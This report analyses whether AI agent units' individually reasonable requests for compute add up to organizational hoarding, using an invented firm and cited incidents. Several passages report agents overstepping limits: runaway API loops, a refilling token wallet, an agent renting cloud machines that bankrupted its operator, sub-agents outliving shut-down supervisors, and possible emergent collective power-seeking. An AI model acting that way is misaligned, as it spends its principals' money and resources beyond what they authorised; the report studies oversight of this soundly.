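# Whether Individually Reasonable Resource Requests by AI Units Add Up to Organizational Hoarding

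## How AI units request resources, and one example firm

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by taking actions such as running code, searching files, sending messages and paying for services. Organizations have begun to hand whole areas of work to such agents, which need computing power, money and other resources to do it. Each agent may have good reasons for the amount it requests, yet the total may exceed what the people in charge would have chosen had they decided it as a single question. Requiring a person with authority to approve each request could prevent this, but how well that works depends on how agents get their resources in the first place.

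### Agents and teams of agents

Definitions of "agent" differ, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of such systems, does not choose between them. In a study of how independently agents work, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defined an agent as "an AI system equipped with tools that allow it to take actions". The notes site jc-aiwiki reproduces this definition and finds it consistent with the programmer Simon Willison's description of a "system that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is any function that the model can call, such as a web search or a command on a computer.

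The model reads the goal, chooses a tool call, reads the result and chooses again, until it judges that it has reached the goal or something stops it. This loop is the important part for resources because nobody knows beforehand how many rounds it will take.

The Index also uses "autonomy" to mean only technical automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition. This report uses "ask" in a similarly limited sense. An agent asks for more computing power when it produces a message requesting it, and the analysis that follows does not depend on whether the agent wants anything.

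Agents now also work under other agents. A lead agent receives a goal, splits it into parts, gives each part to a sub-agent with written instructions, and reads the results. When Anthropic sorted sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, into nine kinds of work, one was "orchestrating other agents or automated pipelines". Agents' tasks have also grown longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by METR, a research organisation, which found that Claude Mythos Preview could complete, about half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person at least 16 hours. According to the blog Winsome Marketing, Anthropic also expects a company of 100 people to increasingly do the work of 1,000, because each employee will sit "atop a pyramid of agents". Anthropic sells agents, so its forecast deserves some discount, but the pyramid structure is the relevant part here.

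An AI unit is an agent, or a team of agents, that has its own task and draws resources to do it. An AI manager is an agent that approves or refuses requests from the units below it. A lead agent that divides up work counts as a manager here only if it also controls a pool of resources and decides who gets how much.

The best public figure for the number of agents working in one organization comes from Anthropic's post of 17 September 2026 on the pace of AI development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor screens every action before an agent takes it. That month it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. If all those decisions came from that platform, each running agent made about 45 an hour around the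 clock. Anthropic designed its monitoring to catch threats and bad behaviour that builds up across agents, so the low blocking rate is not evidence about how many resources agents consume. A request for somewhat more computing power than a task needs would presumably pass.

People still supervise these agents. Anthropic rates Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development, meaning Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude does not operate fully autonomously in any of the work Anthropic measured.

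Anthropic is also an extreme case. Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, can see what more ordinary businesses spend. Its economists Ara Kharazian and Ryan Stevens used that data to look for agents that run unattended, reasoning that the weekend share of AI use should rise if more and more AI work ran without people. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that Sunday's share of the week's tokens (the fragments of text providers use to meter a model's work) fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5% share of card transactions. In most of these firms, then, an employee still starts the work and watches over it. The test does not measure how many agents one employee starts on a weekday, and any pile-up of requests would depend on that number. But it does put a firm that consists mainly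 of agents some way ahead of common practice in 2026.

### What the units draw on

Compute is time on processors, above all on the graphics processors (GPUs) that train and run AI models. It is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. A GPU-hour held by one unit is unavailable to the others, so every organization with many agents ends up dividing its compute somehow. Anthropic has published one such division, for a sample week in July 2026. Safety work received about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research, and about 12% of the computing power used for research that AI itself carried out. The company measured these shares after the fact.

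Each pass through the loop costs money because the model uses tokens to read the latest result and write the next step. Agents also spend money directly on outside services, which they reach through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another. A sub-agent is also a resource, and it uses all the others.

Access rights, the passwords and keys that open an account or a database, can be expensive even though they look free compared with other resources. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon's cloud service $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for a single day. Attackers had taken access keys from one of its servers and used them to run Claude models. The agency had planned its own application around a small, cheap model, with an expected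 bill under $100, but the keys carried full access to Amazon's model service, where every model was available by default. Thieves ran up this charge without any AI agent requesting access, but an agent holding the same keys could have spent as much.

### Limits, budgets and requests

A limit is a number that some mechanism outside the agent enforces. When usage reaches it, the process stops or the next call fails, whatever state the work is in, and the agent may not know the limit exists. A budget is a number given in the agent's instructions, so the agent can plan around it and switch to a method that uses less of the resource as the remainder shrinks. If the organization provides for it, the agent can also write to whoever controls the resource and make a case for more.

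Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) describes a case, reported by the security company Mandiant, in which no limit stopped an accounting agent in time. The agent fell into a loop and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in less than an hour, which is over four calls a second at a little more than $3 each. It generated about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions. According to Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026), a financial-services provider had set the agent to reconcile its ledger. The agent met a corrupted empty entry, the tool for formatting the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction. Churchill recommends "a ceiling that halts" instead of a dashboard that reports, and he is plainly right about this agent.

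A set dollar amount does not by itself limit an agent's spending. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent*, reports that Branden Jenkins, the chief executive of the billing company Maxio, found that one of his agents had used $1,000 in tokens over a weekend, which he called "pretty annoying". Churchill (2026), in *The token wallet that refilled itself*, explains that whenever the agent's balance reached zero, the wallet charged Jenkins's card another $1,000 and the agent kept working.

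Neither agent requested resources from anyone. Both cases arose from missing limits, and a firm that sets proper limits will prevent them. The firm then has to decide how high to set each one. A hard limit will sometimes stop work that the firm wants finished, so firms tend to add a procedure for raising it. Firms already face this choice with human staff. Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping* reports that Apple is putting a hard cap of $200 a day on its engineers' token use, while the media agency PMG sets its cap at $50 and may give a larger budget to people who hit it more than once.

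An AI unit might hold 100 GPU-hours for the week to test a piece of software. By Thursday it has used 85, and it estimates that the remaining tests will take 40. It sends its AI manager these figures and the reason for them, and asks for the missing 25 hours. The manager approves all, some or none of them. The request is the amount the unit asks for, and the grant is the amount it may hold afterwards. A unit can also make its request at the start of the week, but then it has to guess how much it will need.

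The reasons in such a message concern only the tests, because the unit writing it has no information about what another unit could have done with the same 25 hours. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026) describes an agent that set up machines on Amazon's cloud to scan an experimental hobbyist network. One heading in the account reads "Why These Instances Are Required" (an instance is a rented machine). An argument of this kind may be correct that the task requires the machines and still leave out whether the operator can afford them.

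### The example firm

From here on, the calculations use an invented firm, simple enough to work out by hand. A human director runs it on behalf of its owners, who are the principal, the party whose purposes the organization serves. The director is the top-level approver, the human with final authority over the firm's resources. The director oversees 10 AI managers, each with 10 AI units, for a total of 100 units. The only resource is GPU-hours, which the units request weekly.

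A unit's need for GPU time varies from week to week, averaging 100 GPU-hours with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation measures how far values typically lie from their average. It is the square root of the average squared distance from that average. If the unit's needs follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, they fall between 80 and 120 hours in about two weeks out of three, and between 60 and 140 in about 19 out of 20.

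Each unit asks for 130 hours. The 30 hours above its expected need are a buffer against uncertainty, equal to one and a half standard deviations. On the bell curve, a unit with 130 hours runs short in about 7 weeks out of 100, compared with about half of all weeks if it had 100 hours. Averaged over all weeks, the larger grant reduces the shortfall from about 8 hours a week to about 0.6, but increases unused compute from about 8 hours a week to about 31.

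The buffer makes sense for the unit, because its task suffers from a shortage but not from idle hours. The buffer is also not large by the standards of actual agents. *大力投入 AI 未必真能省钱* (roughly, "heavy spending on AI may not save money"), an article on the Chinese news site IT之家, reports a finding by the consultancy McKinsey that the cost of completing a task can differ up to thirtyfold between agents. That figure compares different agents, whereas the 20 hours describe one unit from week to week, so the two are not directly comparable. But a unit that knew little about how many hours it needed could justify asking for well over 130.

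The requests then add up as follows.

| GPU-hours a week | One unit | One manager's ten units | The whole firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected use | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Request | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| Difference | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |

Over a 168-hour week, 13,000 GPU-hours amount to just over 77 GPUs running day and night, while just under 60 would cover the expected use. No unit in this firm has misstated its needs, and none is stuck in a loop. Each of the hundred units can explain its 30 extra hours, and they all give the same reason.

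Some reserve is sensible, though a shared one might be much smaller. Hoarding means roughly that the firm keeps holding more than its owners' purposes warrant and does not readily give it up. Suppose the director reviews the ten managers' totals of 1,300 hours each, finds the reasons for each sound, and approves them. Are the extra 3,000 hours prudence or hoarding, and does that approval settle the question?

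## What would count as hoarding by an organization

An organization hoards when it meets three conditions: it holds more than its principal's purposes warrant, the excess lasts, and it does not release the excess to someone with a better use for it. The example firm, with its extra 3,000 GPU-hours, may well meet the first condition. But one week of requests cannot show whether the firm is being prudent or hoarding, because the other two conditions depend on what happens over the following weeks.

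None of these conditions includes a motive, and US law has a precedent for leaving it out. The Defense Production Act of 1950 bars people from accumulating certain scarce materials "in excess of the reasonable demands of business, personal, or home consumption". A separate clause covers people who accumulate them to resell above the market price. Only that clause depends on why the holder wants the goods, although the criminal penalty applies to willful violations. The ban covers only materials that the President has designated as scarce, or as likely to run short if people accumulate them. The condition on release has a similar effect, because a large stock does little harm when nobody else is short.

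### Measuring excess, duration and release

An organization's holdings should be compared with the amount its principal would choose if it decided the total as a single question, knowing every unit's needs and what else the money could buy. That amount is larger than expected use because the organization needs some reserve, so it can't be read off a usage log. The example firm expects to use about 77% of the hours it holds. The amount its principal would choose is somewhere above 10,000 hours, so the excess is somewhat less than 3,000.

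Management researchers have long studied a similar quantity, organizational slack, meaning resources beyond what an organization's current work requires. *Modeling Organizational Slack*, which tests a model of slack on data from 30 computer firms, describes the concept as ambiguous in theory and in measurement. The choice of measure can change the result. *An examination of the relationship between financial slack and organizational strategy* compares absolute and relative indicators of slack, and only the absolute ones had a consistent relationship with the strategies firms chose. Anyone who claims that a firm holds too much compute should therefore say which measure they used and check whether the claim holds under another.

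To measure duration, the firm can record how long capacity sits idle and in how many budget periods the excess recurs. Agent software already produces relevant data. *AgentRM* (Jianshu She, 2026) analysed more than 40,000 problem reports from six agent frameworks and found complaints about "zombie" processes, which keep their place in a system after they have stopped doing useful work. In tests, 29 zombie agents remained under the ordinary setup and none under the paper's resource manager. If nobody removes them, such agents could meet all three conditions on a small scale, even if nobody wanted the capacity.

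To measure release, the director can run a recall, asking the units to return 20% of their hours for another purpose and recording how much comes back, how quickly, and whether requests climb again in later weeks. The other purpose has to be real, because a unit may have good reason to keep its reserve if nobody else needs it. It also has to be a better use of the hours by the principal's own standards, so a firm is not hoarding if it declines to donate compute to a stranger's worthy project. Another unit may need the hours, the owners may prefer to spend the money elsewhere, or an outside buyer may offer more than the hours are worth to the firm.

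### Hard cases

Whether a reserve was a hoard depends on what the firm could have known when it chose the size, even if the reserve sat idle for years before the firm needed it. If the reserve costs $10,000 a year and would prevent a loss of $200,000, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of needing it exceeds 5%. At exactly 5%, the chance of ten idle years in a row is about 60%, so a long idle spell is weak evidence against a reserve of this kind. Likewise, an emergency in year eleven would not justify a reserve ten times too large.

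A unit can also use up its whole grant by doing low-value work. For example, it might finish its task in 100 hours and spend the other 30 repeating tests that have already passed. The log would show full use. If all hundred units did this, the firm would appear to need all 13,000 hours. The firm can detect this excess only by comparing what the last 30 hours produced with what another unit would have done with them. Judging units by utilisation alone would even reward the practice.

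Suppose the units took the extra hours without asking, but the owners would have agreed if someone had shown them the total and the alternatives. The units exceeded their authority, and the firm should fix its access controls, but the holding was not excessive. Conversely, the director might approve every request on its merits even though she would have refused 13,000 hours if anyone had presented the total as a single choice. The holding is then too large even though she approved every hour. Her approval of the managers' totals is evidence, though not proof, of what the owners' purposes warrant. That evidence is stronger the more she knew about competing uses when she gave her approval.

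Finally, a reserve is not a hoard if the unit returns it as soon as someone asks, even if it was larger than necessary. But this holds only if other people can see the reserve and know they may ask for it. A unit that returns 30 hours on Monday and requests 130 again the next week has not released much, so the director can learn little from one successful recall.

### Growth, waste, commons and power-seeking

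Growth does not always involve excess. If the firm takes on twice as much work, 26,000 hours may be as reasonable as 13,000 were before, but the director would have to check that the owners want the new work.

Waste can be excessive without being hoarding, because wasted resources are used up and cannot be recalled. *HiveMind* (2026) describes a run of eleven uncoordinated agents in which three died after connection and server errors, losing about 135,000 tokens. Agents can also spend a shared budget badly without such errors. *R³-Bench* (2026) gave models six problems to solve under one budget. Without tools and under moderate budget pressure, three of the six models would have done better by splitting the budget equally across the problems.

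In a commons, many users draw on one shared pool, and each bears only part of the harm from depleting it. Overuse depletes the pool, whereas hoarding leaves the stock intact but out of other people's reach. The two can occur together, as when users empty a shared pool to fill private reserves, but an organization can also overuse a commons without hoarding anything.

Deliberate power-seeking by one agent requires the agent to pursue resources or control for ends beyond its task. In the example firm, replacing any one unit with a unit that asks for exactly 100 hours would remove only 30 of the 3,000 excess hours, or 1%. If a single agent had gathered all 3,000 for its own ends, replacing it would remove them all. This check is weaker when every unit runs on the same model, since a tendency in that model could spread the excess just as evenly. Investigators would then have to examine how the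 units behave when extra hours would not affect their tasks.

### Can an organization hoard when no member intends it?

Since the definition contains no motive, an organization can hoard without anyone intending it to. The firm could hold too much for years because each unit keeps a buffer and nobody has the job of recalling unused hours. Philosophers have defended the stronger thesis that a group can hold an attitude none of its members holds.

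Christian List and Philip Pettit developed the best-known version of this view. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) illustrates it with three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is right only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss is bearable.

| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
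|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Every employee rejects the sacrifice. But if the group votes on each of the three conditions separately and derives its decision from the results, it accepts the sacrifice, because each condition has a two-to-one majority. Pettit argues that groups with a lasting purpose come under pressure to decide in roughly this way, because nobody will take them seriously unless they act consistently with their earlier judgments, and a fresh majority vote on every question cannot guarantee consistency. A group that holds itself to its earlier judgments forms and revises its views much as a rational individual does, and Pettit concludes that it is an intentional subject, something with beliefs and intentions of its own. The philosopher Anthony Quinton had argued that to describe a group's beliefs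 is only to summarize what most members believe. The pay case is hard to explain on Quinton's view, because the group's judgment contradicts the judgment of every member.

A director who checks each unit's reasons and accepts whatever total the requests add up to acts similarly to the chairperson. But the employees all had a view on the pay rise, whereas the units have no view on the total, and 13,000 hours can be too many without any logical conflict. The argument about resource requests can therefore succeed even if Quinton is right about groups.

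Saying that an organization hoards could mean that its total resources are excessive and stay so, that it behaves as if it sought more resources, or that it has a goal of seeking more. The aggregation argument holds that locally reasonable requests add up to hoarding even though no unit aims at it. This argument needs only the first claim, so showing that a firm has no mind of its own does not refute it.

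### What evidence the stronger claims would take

The claim about behaviour is testable. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, treat a group as an agent when modelling it as a single goal-directed decision-maker correctly predicts how its behaviour changes under interventions. Their example is a type of learning system with two parts: a critic that predicts the reward each action will bring, and an actor that picks the action with the highest predicted reward. Neither part aims at the reward, but the system as a whole behaves as if reward were its goal.

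The director could run such an intervention by cutting one manager's allocation from 1,300 hours to 1,000 while that team's needs stay the same. If the firm is only a sum of separate requests, its total falls from 13,000 to 12,700 and stays there. If the other nine teams then ask for more until the total is back near 13,000, a model of the firm as seeking 13,000 hours predicts its behaviour better than a list of the units' needs does. She would want to see the same recovery after other changes, such as a rise in the price of compute. The units might respond this way only because each fears that its own cut is next. That would explain the firm's behaviour, but it would still be accurate to describe the firm as seeking 13,000 hours.

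Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, roughly, that a group is an agent only in an empty sense if each member's decision rule stays the same whatever changes elsewhere and the group-level description keeps different inputs to the group's decision distinct. Anything counts as an agent in the empty sense if its supposed goal is indifferent to every outcome. If the example firm's units each ask for 130 hours whatever the price and whatever other teams hold, the firm does not seek compute, but it still holds 13,000 hours.

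Whether a group behaves like one agent can depend on how it combines its members' decisions. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries, with a total of 1,000 citizens, that chose levels of pollution. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict each country's new choice by modelling it as a single agent. When countries decided by median vote, the prediction error was 89% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. When one randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the error was 9% higher than the baseline's. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept with simple assumptions, so it is weak evidence about firms.

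Experiments with language models show that testing each unit alone, before it interacts with others, can miss a bias that emerges in the group. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. Two agents at a time picked a name from a list of ten, and both scored if they matched. The groups settled on a shared name, and some names won more often than others. Agents from two of the four models showed no significant preference when tested before any interaction. In simpler games with two names, a preference appeared in each agent's choices by its third interaction, once it had a history to react to. The group's bias therefore came from the agents' own responses, but a test would have needed to include some history to find it.

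Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, studied something closer to a working firm. Across 12 tasks in consulting and software development, teams of agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed their behavioural specifications less well. One cause was that sub-agents reasoned about narrow parts of a problem and dropped ethical constraints that applied to the whole. A ceiling on total compute also applies to the whole, so units might lose sight of it in the same way, though the experiment concerned ethics, not resources. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews several such studies and points out that none establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. The studies are therefore stronger evidence that problems can appear or grow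 in groups than that perfectly aligned agents produce them.

Showing that an organization has a goal takes more evidence than a total that recovers after cuts. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) sets out List's definition of an intentional agent as one that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and that can act on both. In a firm, the evidence might be a recorded policy of expanding compute, forecasts that people or agents use to carry it out, and later decisions that follow the policy even where the members involved would have chosen otherwise. Pettit would also look for consistency, meaning that the firm gives up the policy when its own records show that the policy defeats its purpose.

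*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sets a lower bar by ascribing goals to a group whenever doing so helps predict its behaviour, which leaves little difference between having a goal and behaving as if one had it. Even by that standard, the paper reports no known case of collective agency among advanced AI agents as of its publication in February 2025. It says that power-seeking could emerge in a group whose members had no use for it individually, but calls discussion of the subject "necessarily quite speculative". It also distinguishes emergent behaviour from mere accumulation, and a hundred separate 30-hour buffers are accumulation.

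## The argument that reasonable requests add up to hoarding

The example firm's 3,000 spare hours come from a hundred separate buffers, and nobody planned the total. The aggregation argument turns that case into a general claim, with four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each unit's request is locally reasonable, meaning that the unit's own task and what the unit knows justify it.
2. A locally reasonable request leaves out what the resource is worth to others.
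3. Whoever decides on the requests judges them one at a time.
4. The organization seldom takes back what it has granted.
5. Therefore the organization comes to hold more than its principal would approve if someone showed the principal the whole total.

Premise 4 is necessary because hoarding means a lasting excess. The other three premises alone would establish at most one week of excess.

Premise 1 assumes that every request is sound. Some real requests are careless or inflated, but those only make the total larger, so the case without them is more interesting. The premise also assumes that units make requests at all. In one experiment, coding agents never asked for more budget, and a firm of such agents would have no requests to add up.

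The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. Premise 2 implies that each unit's request ignores the loss to the rest of the firm, but not that this loss is large. If the firm has already paid for the hours and nobody else can use them, the loss is zero. Units also ignore benefits to others, which can make their requests too small. For example, a unit whose tests catch faults in code that nine other units rely on may ask for fewer hours than the firm would want it to have. The argument must also assume that the last hours each unit asks for are worth more elsewhere.

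### One request at two prices

The example firm's numbers are enough to check that assumption. Suppose the firm loses $20 to delay for each hour of need a unit can't cover. Units request hours in steps of ten and cannot lend them to one another. Because a unit rarely needs far more than its average, each further step covers less need than the one before.

| Raising one unit's weekly hours | Extra need covered, on average | Saving at $20 an hour | Cost if an hour is worth $2 elsewhere | Cost if an hour is worth $5 elsewhere |
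|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 100 to 110 | 4.0 hours | $80 | $20 | $50 |
| From 110 to 120 | 2.3 hours | $46 | $20 | $50 |
| From 120 to 130 | 1.1 hours | $22 | $20 | $50 |
| From 130 to 140 | 0.4 hours | $8 | $20 | $50 |

If an hour is worth $2 elsewhere, the owners would choose 130 hours for each unit, which is what the units ask for. The firm's 13,000 hours then include no excess, even though nobody looked at the total. If an hour is worth $5 elsewhere, the owners would choose 110 per unit, or 11,000 in all. Units that had to pay $5 an hour would also ask for 110, so the total would again be right without anyone checking it.

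Now suppose an hour is worth $5 elsewhere and the units pay nothing. They still ask for 130 hours each, and the firm spends $10,000 a week on 2,000 hours that save it about $6,700. A unit that ignored cost entirely would ask for more than 130, since the next ten hours still save $8.

The request for 130 hours is therefore reasonable for the unit at either price, because its task gains from every hour. It is reasonable for the principal only at $2, when the hours have no better use. The unit would honestly give its manager the same message in both cases, so a reviewer who checks only the unit's reasons cannot tell the two cases apart.

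Charging units for resources discourages hoarding only if they have to give something up to pay. The agent whose wallet refilled automatically over a weekend paid for every token without giving anything up.

### Whether models weigh one task against another

A firm might skip the charge and tell its units to consider what others could do with the hours. *R³-Bench* offers some evidence on how well models make that kind of comparison, although it tests one model dividing its own budget among six problems rather than rival units competing for resources.

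Each set contained three easy problems, two medium and one hard, all worth one point, and the researchers built 50 sets in each of mathematics, programming and abstract reasoning. They gave a model either 20% or 80% of the resources it had used on such sets when it had no limit. They also ran every problem separately at several budget levels, five times at each, to learn which problems the model could solve and how many resources it needed. They used those runs to calculate the split of the shared budget that would have produced the most correct answers.

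That split beat the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons, which covered six models, both budgets and all three subjects, with and without tools. The one tie came from Claude Opus 4.8, doing mathematics with tools on the 20% budget. Without tools, models solved on average 1.16 fewer problems out of six than the best split would have allowed. The gap varied widely. On abstract reasoning, without tools and on the 20% budget, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.34 correct answers, while the best split gave 1.94.

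The models' mistakes look a lot like premise 2. The researchers shuffled the problems, so a problem's position was unrelated to its difficulty. Yet on the tight budget without tools, the first problem took between 20.5% and 52.9% of a model's output, when an equal share would have been about 17%. Of the six models that could use tools on that budget, four missed solvable problems mainly because they had spent the budget on other ones.

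The best split is a harsh standard because it requires knowing afterwards which problems the model could solve using little of the budget. The equal split is a milder standard. It beat three of the six models on the 80% budget without tools, although the count given in the paper's results section is four.

The benchmark also fixed the total budget, so it cannot show that models would take too much if the total were not fixed. On the looser budget, four of the six models failed most often by abandoning a problem after partial progress, which means they used too few resources on it. The evidence supports the narrower claim that models often weigh tasks against each other badly, even when they can see all of them. A unit in a firm sees only its own task, so it is in a worse position to make that comparison.

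The researchers required three of the models to try every problem once before spending a second step on any problem. Programming scores rose for all three, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro going from 2.60 correct answers to 4.10, but results in the other two subjects were mixed.

### Small steps to a total nobody would choose

Judging requests one at a time can lead to mistakes even when the reviewer knows the price, because the price may depend on the total. Suppose the example firm can rent 11,000 hours a week at $2 each and must pay $5 for each additional hour. The director reviews the requests in order. The first 84 come to 10,920 hours, all at the lower price, so she rightly approves 130 for each. The last 16 units face the higher price, so she gives them 110 each.

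Each decision was correct at the price when she made it. The total is 12,680 hours, but she would have chosen 11,000 if she had considered all hundred requests together. The extra 1,680 hours cost $8,400 and save about $5,700. Some units also have larger buffers only because they asked early.

The economist Alfred Kahn named this pattern in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. According to Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), it was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway could not earn enough to continue and closed the line in May 1959, to the commuters' dismay.

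If a hundred consumers each choose x and the market responds with X, the sum of their choices, they might still not have voted for X. Kahn blamed "the narrowness of the contexts" in which the consumer "exercises his sovereignty", since a shopper decides on one small purchase at a time. He suggested asking what each person would have pledged every year to keep the trains. If the pledges totaled more than people had spent on tickets, the closure was to that extent a market failure.

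The travellers ended up with too little of something and the firm ends up with too much, but the cause is similar. Travellers could buy a ticket for one trip but not a share in the line's survival, and no unit's request accounts for what the hours are worth elsewhere. It counts against the argument that the firm has a director who can choose on behalf of all the units, whereas no one in Ithaca could choose for all the travellers.

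A single decision-maker can also end up badly off through a series of choices that each seem reasonable. Warren Quinn's *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990) describes someone who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and he cannot feel the difference between one setting and the next. Each week he may stay at his current setting or earn $10,000 by going up one, but he may never go back down. He seems to have a good reason to go up every time, but if he keeps going, he ends with $10 million and pain so bad that he would gladly give up the money to return to 0.

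The puzzle matters here because it involves no rival units that ignore each other's losses. *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) applies it to the environment, arguing that even a unified group can cause ruin through individually negligible effects. A grant of ten hours adds less than 0.1% to a total of 13,000, so a director might treat every such grant as making no difference.

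The main reply is that the steps cannot all be harmless. Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, build on earlier work by Arntzenius and McCarthy. They ask the wearer to record how she feels at each setting, many times over. If every setting felt exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 would feel like setting 0, which is painless. But setting 1,000 is excruciating, so at least one step must have changed something, perhaps only the chance of feeling a certain level of pain. She might feel slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. She then has to decide whether $10,000 is worth the extra percentage point.

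In another version of the puzzle, steps have small drawbacks, but the money outweighs them every time. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that when two options are close on one measure, Alice ignores that measure and decides on the other. They illustrate this shortcut with job applicants. Suppose A, B and C score 2, 3 and 4 for intelligence and 6, 4 and 2 for experience, and an employer ignores one-point gaps. He prefers A to B and B to C on experience. Between A and C, both gaps are too large to ignore, so he decides on intelligence, which he considers more important, and prefers C to A. This makes his preferences circular. Voorhoeve and Binmore argue that a rational person who saw this would revise at least one of the preferences.

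Not everyone accepts this. *Vague Projects* examines several proposed solutions and objects that some of them reject very intuitive assumptions about which preferences are acceptable. Budolfson (2024) was still discussing the case in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, more than thirty years after Quinn described it.

The reply is stronger for compute than for pain, because compute hours have a price. At $5 an hour, raising a unit from 110 to 120 hours costs $50 and saves $46. A director who writes down both numbers will stop, whatever she thinks about the self-torturer. But a $4 loss is easy to approve. Across a hundred units it comes to about $420 a week, and the next step, from 120 to 130 hours, loses about $2,800 more.

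### Shared pools and grants that expire

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, comes close to making the argument directly about AI agents. It describes a hypothetical organization that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of API credits, refilled daily. Each agent calls the API whenever a call advances its task, and none has a reason to save credits. The pool runs out well before the end of the day and every task stalls, including those of agents that used little.

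Reid and colleagues discuss this among failures between organizations with different interests, but their example requires only one organization. They also cite the GovSim experiment, in which groups of language models drew on a renewable stock in scenarios based on fishing, pasture and pollution. With neutral instructions, the models usually used up the stock quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. GovSim is a simulation with a few simple settings, so it is better evidence of what models do by default than of how a firm's agents would behave under instructions to conserve.

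Their remedies include pricing, quotas and rationing, which is consistent with the calculation for the example firm. They add that when many individually reasonable actions together cause harm, investigators can attribute it only to the agents as a group, because no single step caused it. A director therefore could not trace the excess 2,000 hours to any one unit.

But the team is not hoarding the pool by using it up, because nobody holds the credits by evening and the pool is full again the next day. Premises 1 to 3 apply to this team, but premise 4 does not, because the organization's grant expires every night.

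Grants can outlive their purpose if they have no end date. Reid and colleagues describe cases where a supervisor agent is shut down but the sub-agents it launched keep running unseen. They recommend that shutting down a supervisor also shut down all its sub-agents, that agents have a time limit, and that the platform cap how many can run at once and what they can consume. These rules would make premise 4 false for most of what agents hold.

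It isn't strictly true of the example firm either, since each grant lasts a week. The director could make it true by signing a year's contract for 13,000 hours a week based on a single week's requests. The excess would then last a year even if every unit cut its request the following Monday. Without such a contract, the excess lasts only as long as the units repeat their requests and someone approves them each week.

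## The objection that someone at the top must still say yes

The approver objection is that nothing accumulates unless someone with authority approves it. In the example firm, a unit that asks for 130 hours holds none of them until its manager or the director grants them. The firm's excess lasts only while someone keeps approving it, and the four premises do not imply that the director must approve anything.

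The director can use this power without reading a hundred messages. She can cap the firm at 11,000 hours a week, tell the ten managers, and refuse anything beyond that. Premise 3, that whoever decides judges the requests one at a time, then describes a habit she can drop. If the firm ends up with 13,000 hours anyway, she either knowingly accepted the total or was negligent in not checking it. Firms had both problems long before they had AI units, and the remedy is a more careful director.

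Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) go further in *Informal Authority in Organizations*, asserting that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. On this view, a manager's grant stands only because the director lets it stand. But they allow that bosses may delegate decisions informally, which weakens the objection.

### Companies that cap AI spending

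Senior managers do refuse requests. Gurman's *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*, citing people with knowledge of the change, reports that Apple cut the daily token allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200 in October 2026 and planned to go as low as $100 for some teams. Many groups outside engineering already had a $100 limit, and Apple had considered $25 for some teams. Staff who need more can ask senior leadership for an exemption. Apple declined to comment. This limit is softer than the hard cap that Digiday described, but it fits the objection well because someone at the top set the limit and can refuse requests to exceed it.

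ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs* reports that Uber limited staff to $1,500 a month in June 2026, only after it had used up its annual AI budget in four months. The director of the example firm could impose a uniform limit like this right away, because it doesn't require knowing what any one engineer is doing.

But a limit on each person does not cap the company's total spending. Willison (2026) quotes Bloomberg's report that Uber's limit applies to each coding tool separately, and he calculates that an engineer with two tools could still spend $36,000 a year. The total can therefore grow with the number of people and tools. In a firm of AI units it could grow faster, since some units can start sub-agents.

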